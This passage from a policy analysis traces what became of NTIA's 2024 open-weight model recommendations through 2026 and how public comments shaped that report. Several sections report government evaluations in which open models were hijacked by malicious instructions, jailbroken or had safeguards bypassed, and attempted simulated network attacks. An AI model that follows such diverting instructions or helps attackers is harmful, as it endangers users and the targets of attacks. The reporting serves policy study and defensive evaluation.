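Suppose tests show that a person with a specialized master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon, and that a specialty supplier sells the materials without legal restrictions. The cell for this case contains "1 or 2," which means officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

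If the government then regulates the materials heavily, the same person falls into a cell marked 0, and no restriction on models is necessary. But if a later model allows someone with only a bachelor's degree to make the weapon, the answer changes to 1. That cell doesn't include further limits on materials, presumably because they are already tightly controlled. In this example, models are restricted only when controls on materials have failed to contain the danger.

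NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration, and a working version would need to settle several questions, including who decides. NTIA wrote that "the government agency responsible for managing the risk scenario," which it did not name, "may or may not decide to recommend" a response. It did not say who would receive the recommendation or have to act on it. It mentioned export control law and new legislation as possible sources of legal authority but did not examine either in detail.

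The first indicator would also be difficult to measure. A degree is a rough measure of laboratory skill, and a test has to measure what people can do with a model's help. Even Active Site's laboratory trial in 2025 was too small to detect a moderate effect, and it did not compare people with different degrees.

The grid also omits two things that NTIA considered essential elsewhere. It has no comparison with what people could do without the new model, which is the point of NTIA's test of marginal risk. It also doesn't distinguish between an ability that only closed models have and one already available in open weights. Officials still have time to prevent an open release if only closed models have the ability, but response 1 would come too late to do much good if open weights already provide it.

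### The last months of the Biden administration

NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and effectively respond to many of the risks from foundation models. Its recommendation depended on the government building that capacity. Monitoring prevents a dangerous release only if officials discover the danger in time and can act on it. If they discover half the dangers in time and can act on half of those, they prevent a quarter of the dangerous releases. If they have no power to act, they prevent none, although an early warning may still help defenders prepare.

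The AI Safety Institute had the best chance of becoming the center of this system. In August 2024, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both were closed frontier models, the kind NTIA wanted to use as an early warning. But the tests were voluntary, and they did not result from NTIA's report, which described plans the institute already had.

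The Commerce Department also proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required developers to report regularly on training runs above 10^26 operations, including safety test results. The proposal came closest to the compulsory disclosure that NTIA had in mind. The department had not finished the regulation when President Trump took office in January 2025, less than six months after NTIA published its report, and revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the developers' reports. The revocation did not cancel NTIA's report, which had never been binding, but it ended much of the program that NTIA had expected to build on.

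In its final week, the Biden administration issued the first US export controls on the weights of AI models. Under the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, companies would have needed a license to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to many countries. The controls exempted models with published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one.

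Officials justified the exemption on the grounds that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. This went further than NTIA, which had said it could not tell whether they did. The exemption also had the odd result that a developer might have needed a license to give its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone.

The controls on weights had little practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. Officials objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with other countries. Their objections were not about open weights, which the framework did not restrict.

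### From safety institute to standards center

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He criticized the use of national security as a pretext for regulation and directed CAISI to help American companies and test AI systems for security risks. The government thus kept an office that could evaluate advanced models.

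The administration set out its policy on open models the following month in America's AI Action Plan. The plan left the decision to publish weights to developers and committed the government to creating a supportive environment for those who did. It included more access to computing power for researchers through the National AI Research Resource, which NTIA had also favored. It also assigned NTIA to bring companies and others together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

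The plan's position on openness was closer to NTIA's third option than its second, but the plan also included some monitoring. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and study models from China. Federally funded institutions were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders and customers, which is an example of response 2 in NTIA's grid.

CAISI published its first major public evaluation of open models on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

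CAISI also found that, in simulations, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The hijacking result matters to any business that uses DeepSeek's models. The jailbreaking result is less useful for judging the danger from people who download the weights, because those who can remove the safeguards do not need a jailbreaking prompt. CAISI (2026) made this point in its later assessment of GLM-5.2.

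The evaluation did part of what NTIA had recommended. CAISI compared open models with closed ones and examined how widely people used them, finding that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. But it did not publish a threshold for acting on the results. Lutnick drew the political conclusion that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That is a reason to prefer American models, whereas NTIA had wanted evidence on whether weights from any country posed too much added risk.

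CAISI has become faster at evaluating models. The first evaluation appeared eight months after DeepSeek released R1. GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it 22 days later. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on July 23.

This was close to the pre-release testing NTIA had suggested, though Moonshot's schedule made it possible. In one test, Kimi K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and the safeguards did not stop it from trying. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could successfully attack a well-protected company.

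Officials had useful evidence before the planned release, but no power to delay it. Moonshot is a Chinese company, and neither government had published a rule for how it would respond if the model performed above an agreed level. Defenders received a few days' warning, which has some value but is much less than NTIA's plan required.

### The review of frontier models in 2026

President Trump returned to the testing of advanced models on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In it, he praised his administration for removing the constraints its predecessor had placed on developers, but he also created a voluntary system for developers to give the government early access to their models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called this the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating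 frontier models before deployment.

In outline, officials use a classified set of tests to measure a model's hacking ability and to decide how capable a "covered frontier model" must be. The director of the National Security Agency plays a leading role, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer can then let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

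The order finally gave the government something like NTIA's combination of an indicator and a threshold, but it covered only hacking, and the threshold was not public. Trump also expressly ruled out using the order to require a license for developing or publishing models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The review also left out open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that three people familiar with the policy had told Politico it would not apply to open models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described a narrower exemption, covering only open models made by American companies. It is hard to know which description is right because the administration completed the framework in August but had still not published it by September 10,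 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Part of this arrangement matches NTIA's advice to test the best closed models, but NTIA also wanted some open models tested before release. Exempting open models makes little difference while they are too weak to reach the threshold for review. Once one is dangerous enough to reach it, officials would skip a model that nobody can recall after release, while still reviewing closed models that their developers can withdraw.

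Findings about GLM-5.3 in September 2026 showed that this situation might be close. CAISI found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic sells a competing product, but the conclusion that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak does not depend on its figures. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of removing the safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

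An American review could have helped defenders use the months before a model like GLM-5.3 arrived, but it would not have caught GLM-5.3 itself, because its Chinese developer had no obligation to take part. Anthropic had voluntarily given defenders this kind of help by limiting access to its Mythos Preview model to a selected group of them, a form of the structured access NTIA had discussed. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

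### What exists and what does not

By December 2026, the federal government had built some parts of the system NTIA recommended, mostly those for testing. It had done much less to decide in advance how to respond to the test results.

| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test leading closed models | Exists, through voluntary agreements |
| Compare open models with closed ones | Exists; CAISI publishes assessments, mainly of Chinese models |
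| Test some open models before release | No regular program; Kimi K3 was an isolated case |
| Compulsory audits | No federal requirement |
| Thresholds linked to responses | No public system; a classified threshold for hacking decides which models qualify for voluntary review |
| Support for open models | Official policy since July 2025 |
| Power to restrict dangerous weights | No new authority written for the purpose |

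California has gone further than the federal government on disclosure. Since January 2026, state law has required developers of the largest models, open or closed, to publish information about risks and testing when they release a new model. The law does not require a government license or give California general power to stop releases.

Federal officials also know little about where people use open models. In their November 2026 report, the House committees devoted one group of recommendations to learning "what is running." NTIA had listed adoption among the factors officials should measure. Download counts cannot replace this information, since one person may download a model and never use it while another builds it into a product with millions of customers.

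Support for open models has also been uneven. In August 2026, the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 critical technologies, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). The following month, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that policymakers were paying surprisingly little attention to what the government should do about open weights. He wanted the development of safer American open-weight models to become a national priority.

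In December, the Business Software Alliance, which had answered NTIA's request in 2024, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the group pointed to lower costs across the economy. By then the main proposals for limits concerned Americans' use of Chinese models, whereas NTIA's three options had concerned whether developers should be free to publish model weights.

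The later measures are hard to trace to NTIA's report. CAISI attributed its DeepSeek evaluation to the AI Action Plan and did not mention NTIA. The plan's support for open models matches some of NTIA's advice, but it also fits the Trump administration's general opposition to regulating AI and its wish to compete with China.

The report is more likely to have influenced the exemption for open weights in the January 2025 export rule. The Commerce Department, NTIA's parent agency, issued the exemption less than six months after the report, under the same president and for similar reasons. But American export rules had exempted most published technology for decades, so officials might well have exempted open weights without NTIA's inquiry.

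## How far the comments shaped the report

It is hard to tell how much the public's comments affected NTIA's report. NTIA wrote that its findings were "based in large part on this feedback," meaning the 332 comments, two public events and other outreach. But Aaronson found that NTIA barely referred to the comments and never showed how they had influenced its advice to the President.

Each account is partly right. NTIA quoted dozens of commenters in its endnotes, often at length, which Aaronson's critique does not mention. But few of the quotations concern the recommendations, and Davidson, the head of NTIA, had stated the agency's view on some central points before the comment period ended.

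### Aaronson's critique

Aaronson used a set of questions that she and Adam Zable had developed in 2023 to study how governments consulted people about national AI strategies. They ask how and when officials engaged with citizens, what information they provided, whether a broad range of people knew about the proposal, who took part, and whether officials gave evidence of having used the feedback. She then placed the inquiry on a scale from the International Association for Public Participation, which has five levels:

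- **Inform:** officials give the public balanced information.
- **Consult:** officials ask for people's views and tell them how these affected the decision.
- **Involve:** officials work with the public throughout, so that they understand and consider its concerns.
- **Collaborate:** the public helps to develop the options and choose among them.
- **Empower:** the public makes the final decision.

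Aaronson concluded that NTIA had informed and consulted the groups it usually deals with, but had done little at the higher levels of public participation. She was generous on a strict reading, because consulting includes telling people what difference their views made. The only evidence she found that NTIA had done so was a March 2024 speech in which Davidson described what the agency had already learned.

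Aaronson also tried to find out from NTIA how it had used the comments, but nobody there explained it to her. In August 2024 she wrote to the staff member named in the Federal Register notice, who was about to go on vacation and did not answer her later emails. On September 26 she contacted Davidson, who replied immediately and helped arrange a discussion with his staff for October 4. NTIA then canceled it. Aaronson gives no reason for the cancellation, so it is poor evidence of how the staff had used the comments months earlier.

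The scale measures how much power the public has over a decision, and a higher level is not always better. NTIA could not have reached the top level, because President Biden had asked for advice and kept the decision for himself. Aaronson also found that the commenters were not a representative sample of the public, which is a reason not to give them more power. An agency that wanted to involve ordinary citizens would have had to recruit them. Baobao Zhang, a professor at Syracuse University, did this on a small scale in 2023, using foundation money to pay 40 people to hear from experts and discuss the risks of AI in a virtual assembly.

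### What the endnotes contain

In most of the main text of its final report, NTIA mentions commenters only occasionally and usually without naming them. Aaronson's statement that NTIA left any details about the public response out of the report is fair for that text but wrong about the endnotes. NTIA cited 52 commenters in 73 of its 286 endnotes, for a total of 143 citations if each commenter is counted once per endnote. This count leaves out the joint letter to Secretary Raimondo, which NTIA cited three times, and a response from another federal agency.

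| Camp | Commenters cited | Citations | Most often cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source groups, smaller developers and their allies | 10 | 38 | Hugging Face (8), Mozilla (6) |
| Civil rights and consumer groups | 6 | 27 | Center for Democracy & Technology (12), ACLU and partners (6) |
| Safety and security groups and experts | 8 | 14 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (5), Anthony Barrett (3) |
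| RAND and CSET, which had mixed views | 2 | 14 | RAND (9) |
| Trade associations | 9 | 12 | Three groups with 2 each |
| Frontier developers | 4 | 10 | Google (4) |
| Academics | 2 | 8 | AI Policy and Governance Working Group (5) |
| Others | 11 | 20 | IBM and Intel (4 each) |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, the first row includes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and New America's Open Technology Institute, and the civil rights row includes Thorn and Access Now, which mostly warned about harm. But moving a few commenters would not change the finding that NTIA cited supporters of openness much more often than groups that wanted limits. Most commenters favored openness, so this is not clear evidence of bias.

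NTIA did not cite every major filer. It cited comments from many of the Open Source Initiative's allies but not the Initiative's own. The omission of MIRI matters more, because MIRI made one of the most detailed cases for keeping the weights of powerful models private, and no group that NTIA cited made quite the same argument.

Individuals sent about three-quarters of the comments but account for six of the 143 citations (4%). NTIA cited four individuals by name: Barrett, Caleb Withers, G.S. Hans and Michael Weinberg. It cited no anonymous comment. Roughly half of the organizations that commented appear in the endnotes, compared with fewer than 2% of individuals. Much of this difference is reasonable, since organizations supplied most of the detailed argument, but few individuals could see any sign that NTIA had read their comments.

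NTIA also relied on comments much more in some parts of its report than in others.

| Part of the report | Endnotes | Citations of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background, method and introduction to the risks | 32 | 36 |
| Public safety, including weapons and cyberattacks | 49 | 5 |
| Geopolitics | 8 | 5 |
| Effects on society | 64 | 15 |
| Competition, innovation and research | 54 | 48 |
| Uncertainty about the future | 19 | 6 |
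| The three policy options | 34 | 26 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 2 |

A third of the citations are in the part on competition, innovation and research, which is unsurprising because companies and advocacy groups know a good deal about what start-ups need. On weapons and cyberattacks, NTIA drew mainly on published research, such as RAND's experiment on planning biological attacks and the British assessment of how AI would affect hacking.

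In the endnotes to its recommendations, NTIA cited only two comments, RAND's on what structured access usually involves and the Center for Democracy & Technology's on the First Amendment. Neither citation is about whether the government should monitor open models. Comments could still have influenced the recommendations through the earlier analysis, where NTIA cited many more of them, but readers cannot trace the central recommendation to particular comments.

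### Endnote 30

The longest list of comments is in endnote 30. It supports NTIA's statement that commenters "generally agreed" that marginal risk was a suitable basis for its analysis. NTIA quoted 17 comments there:

- four from the open-source camp (Databricks, GitHub, Mozilla and the Open Technology Institute);
- three from trade associations (the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Business Software Alliance and the Consumer Technology Association);
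- two each from frontier developers (Meta and Microsoft), academics (the Stanford filing and the AI Policy and Governance Working Group), and consumer and civil liberties groups (Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy & Technology);
- one from a security group (the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security);
- three from other organizations (Holistic AI, the Partnership on AI and the AI Healthcare Working Group).

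The support is broad but somewhat weaker than it looks. The quotations represent only 16 filings, because NTIA credited a Stanford passage to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group. Not all of the filings address the method. The Stanford signatories asked NTIA directly to consider marginal risk, but Databricks only used the term while arguing that the benefits of open models were greater. The Johns Hopkins center credited the idea to Kapoor and his colleagues, several of whom had also signed the Stanford filing.

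The quotations also support only part of the test NTIA later used. Most commenters who explained what they meant wanted to compare open models with closed models and existing technology, and the Center for Democracy & Technology added smaller models to the comparison. None clearly proposed NTIA's third condition, that a new model must add to the risk from weights already released. NTIA may have found support for it elsewhere in the docket, or its staff may have added it themselves.

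Endnote 30 omits OpenAI, Google, the ACLU, EPIC and every safety group except the Johns Hopkins center. NTIA quoted no one who doubted the marginal-risk approach, although it acknowledged disagreement on other subjects. For example, endnote 32, on how quickly open models catch up, uses "But see" to introduce the three commenters who doubted that anyone could give a reliable general estimate. MIRI argued in its comment that there was no rigorous way to compare the costs and benefits of publishing weights, which could be read as an objection to the marginal-risk approach.

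NTIA cited cautious commenters elsewhere, but often on minor points. It cited the Center for AI Policy once, for its estimate of the lag, the Future of Life Institute once, for the uncontroversial point that openness is a matter of degree, and the Future Society once, in a note on pornographic images. These endnotes don't mention that the Center for AI Policy wanted the government to keep high-risk weights private.

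Other cautious proposals received fairer treatment. NTIA quoted Barrett's plan for staged release in full, and it quoted the Transformative Futures Institute's recommendation of structured access. It also quoted RAND and Barrett on other ways researchers could get many of the benefits of open weights. So NTIA recorded disagreement about particular measures, but not the more basic argument that developers should have to show a powerful model is safe before publishing it.

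A few citations do not fit the sentences they are attached to. NTIA wrote that accessible weights help regulators and researchers oversee AI, but the endnote quotes Barrett's warning that users can easily remove the safeguards from such models. NTIA also cited Withers after a sentence about research for the public good, but the quotation is about what makes a good programming model. These may be editing mistakes, but they show that a citation does not prove that a comment affected the argument.

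### Requests and outcomes

The table compares what each camp asked for with what NTIA recommended, as another test of the comments' influence. "Partly adopted" means that NTIA accepted the aim but left out an important part of the request or made it conditional.

| Camp | Request | Outcome | What NTIA recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source groups and smaller developers | Leave developers free to publish weights | Adopted | No restrictions for the time being |
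| Open-source groups and smaller developers | Regulate harmful uses instead of publication | Partly adopted | Such measures where they work best, with restrictions on models still possible |
| Frontier developers | Minimize restrictions and support common standards for testing (Meta) | Adopted | No restrictions for now, and standardized tests |
| Frontier developers | Have developers test very costly models for catastrophic risk (OpenAI) | Partly adopted | Tests of leading models, but no rule based on cost |
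| Frontier developers | Consider a long trial as a service before publishing the most capable models (Google) | Not adopted | Staged release remained a possible restriction |
| Safety and security groups | Keep high-risk weights from becoming widely available (Center for AI Policy) | Not adopted | Restrictions only if later evidence justified them |
| Safety and security groups | Prepare narrow export controls for biological dangers (Johns Hopkins) | Partly adopted | Preparation to restrict some classes of model, but no specific control |
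| Academics | Judge open models by their marginal risk | Adopted | A stricter version of the same test |
| Academics | Fund research on the risks | Adopted | Research inside and outside government |
| Academics | Allow short delays in proportion to the risk | Partly adopted | Tests of some models before release, but no general delay |
| Trade associations | Base any rules on evidence of added risk | Adopted | Significant evidence before any limit on access |
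| Civil rights and consumer groups | Keep policy flexible (Public Knowledge) | Adopted | Continuing evaluation and thresholds that officials could revise |
| Civil rights and consumer groups | Require audits and transparency (ACLU and partners) | Partly adopted | Audits and disclosure, compulsory "if appropriate" |

The exact totals depend on which requests are counted, but NTIA generally adopted requests that several camps shared, such as gathering evidence and avoiding immediate restrictions. It was much less willing to accept limits that would have delayed or prevented a model's release before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous. The safety groups are the only camp in the table without a fully adopted request.

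The Johns Hopkins center, a security group, made the request that most resembles NTIA's overall plan. It wanted the government to prepare export controls for use "when and if they become relevant," much as NTIA wanted the government to be "prepared to act if heightened risks emerge." NTIA knew of the center's proposal, because it quoted the passage in endnote 216, but that endnote supports a sentence about uncertainty, not the recommendation. Waiting while preparing to act is also an obvious compromise, which NTIA's staff could easily have thought of on their own.

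### Citation and influence

A comment influenced the report if NTIA would have written something different without it. Agreement between the two is weak evidence of influence. NTIA would have advised against restrictions if it had simply followed the majority of commenters, but it might have given the same advice for other reasons.

Stronger evidence comes from passages where NTIA's only sources were comments. NTIA stated that leading laboratories had already built on Llama 2's design, citing only the Center for a New American Security, which had said this about Chinese laboratories in nearly the same words. NTIA also cited only comments, in endnote 32, for its statement that open models were likely to match closed ones "within months or years". CSET's point about the burden of running an API also appears in the analysis, as a possible drawback of moving away from open research.

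The comments gave NTIA facts and arguments that it probably would not have included otherwise. It is less likely that any one of them changed the recommendation. In its request for comment, for example, NTIA had asked about the lag, so the commenters supplied estimates for a question the agency already considered important.

President Biden's executive order had set the terms of the inquiry. In endnote 261, NTIA described the order's reporting requirement for developers as consistent with its own recommendation to collect evidence. As an agency of the same administration, NTIA had good reason to recommend more of what the President had begun, whatever the public said. But the order did not settle whether to restrict model weights, so it can explain only part of the outcome.

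The paper on marginal risk by Kapoor and his colleagues predated the Stanford filing. NTIA cited the paper in 15 endnotes, more than it cited any commenter, and used its definition of marginal risk word for word when discussing harms to society. The Stanford filing may therefore have mattered less than the research behind it. The two are hard to separate, since some of the same people wrote both, and the filing brought the paper's method directly to NTIA's attention.

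Some of the tougher recommendations also had a source other than the public comments. NTIA's separate report on AI accountability, published in March 2024, recommended that the government require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems where needed. NTIA cited that report when it discussed audits of foundation models. Civil rights groups had also asked for audits, but NTIA did not need their comments to arrive at the idea.

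### Davidson's speeches and career

Davidson's speeches are the best evidence that NTIA had formed some of its views early. According to Aaronson, when he opened the inquiry on December 13, 2023, he said that its recommendations would seek to maximize the value of open-source AI tools while minimizing the harms. This did not commit NTIA to any policy, but he seemed to expect that open models would continue to be available.

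He was more specific on March 21, 2024, six days before the deadline, when he said that NTIA had "already learned" the importance of marginal risk. He also said it had been encouraged to hear that the choice was not simply between open and closed models, and he described a "gradient of openness." The first idea corresponds to endnote 30, which cites 17 comments, and the second to endnote 23, which cites eight. Together these make up 25 of the 143 citations.

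NTIA therefore probably did not get the ideas from most of those comments. At least some of them, such as the one from Databricks, arrived on the last day. NTIA could have learned about marginal risk from early comments or from the public events, and Kapoor had spoken at the launch in December. Another possible source is published work, such as a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman that described a gradient of release and that NTIA cited several times. Later comments may still have made the staff more confident, or shown them that both companies and their critics would accept the approach.

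Aaronson also describes a speech at Yale Law School in which Davidson said that open foundation models should be audited. Davidson gave the speech on March 27, the day the comment period ended, so the staff can hardly have finished reading the comments.

Davidson's career may have made him sympathetic to open technology before the inquiry began. He had worked for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Google, the Open Technology Institute and Mozilla. These four organizations account for 26 of the 143 citations (18%), and all but Google had supported the joint letter defending open models.

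This does not show that Davidson favored his former employers. The Center for Democracy & Technology's long comment discussed several subjects in detail, so any careful reader might have cited it often, and NTIA did not follow Google's suggestion of a trial period. More plausibly, Davidson's experience made certain arguments familiar and persuasive to him. If so, these groups' comments would have confirmed his views more than they changed them.

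### Other parts of the government

In its May 2024 response, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distinguished harm that someone deliberately uses a model to cause from harm that the model's user does not want, such as harm from a security flaw in a model that a power company has installed. CISA thought developers could reduce unwanted harms by building protections into their models from the start.

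NTIA made the same distinction and wrote that unwanted harms were easier to prevent than deliberate ones. The two endnotes that follow quote the same passage from CISA. This is one of the clearest signs of influence in the report, because the reasoning is so similar and NTIA cites no other source for it.

But NTIA was less confident than CISA about the safety of open models. CISA expected responsibly developed open models to be less prone to harm and misuse, on the whole, than models the public could not audit. NTIA concluded that it could not tell whether open weights helped attackers more than defenders.

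Other agencies could have influenced the report in ways the public cannot see. Biden's order required consultation with the Secretary of State, but the report's endnotes cite no advice from the State Department. Federal Trade Commission staff published an article on open-weight models on July 10, 2024, less than three weeks before NTIA's report, and NTIA quoted its account of how such models could help competition. NTIA also wrote, in an example about a decision on weapons, that agencies with expertise should take the lead in their own fields. It is unclear how many agencies read drafts or asked for changes.

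### Reactions from commenters

Public Knowledge was pleased with the process and the result. In a statement on the day of publication, its senior policy counsel, Nick Garcia, said that diverse stakeholders had informed the report through the open comment process. The group also pointed out that its own comment had recommended flexible regulation and argued that open models were compatible with safe development. The Open Technology Institute, which had asked NTIA to focus on marginal risk, also welcomed the result.

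These reactions show that some commenters recognized their own arguments in the report, which counts against Aaronson's image of talking to a brick wall. But they are not good evidence that the comments caused the result, because both groups wanted NTIA to leave open weights unrestricted and would probably have been pleased however it reached that conclusion. A favorable response from a group whose main request NTIA had rejected would be better evidence about the quality of the process.

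Public Knowledge also made the report sound more favorable to openness than it was. Garcia emphasized that concrete evidence did not support many of the arguments for restrictions, but NTIA had declined to rule out future restrictions.

### What would settle the question

Dated drafts would be the most useful records for judging the comments' influence. If an outline from before March 27, 2024, already contained the three policy options and the plan to monitor open models, the comments could have refined the recommendation but not produced it. If the plan first appeared in April or May, and a staff memo linked it to particular filings, NTIA's account would be much more convincing. Drafts could also show where the third condition for marginal risk came from.

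NTIA's staff had many comments to read in a short time, so they probably summarized them or sorted them by subject. Those records could show whether the staff read the comments from individuals closely, and whether they considered MIRI's arguments before leaving them out. Meeting records and other agencies' remarks on the drafts would help separate the public's influence from the government's.

Anyone can request NTIA's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the law lets agencies withhold many documents that contain internal advice or deliberation, which often include drafts and staff memos. Biden White House records come under separate rules, and the public cannot request them until January 2030. Even then, some confidential advice to the President may remain closed for several more years.

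Interviews with the people who wrote the report could fill some of the gaps. The most useful question would be which passage or recommendation they changed after reading a comment, and what it had said before. Asking only whether the comments mattered would be less helpful, since NTIA has already said publicly that they did. Staff who worked on the early drafts could also explain what they expected to recommend when the inquiry opened. Their memories would need checking against dated documents, because people often find it hard to remember when they first reached a conclusion.
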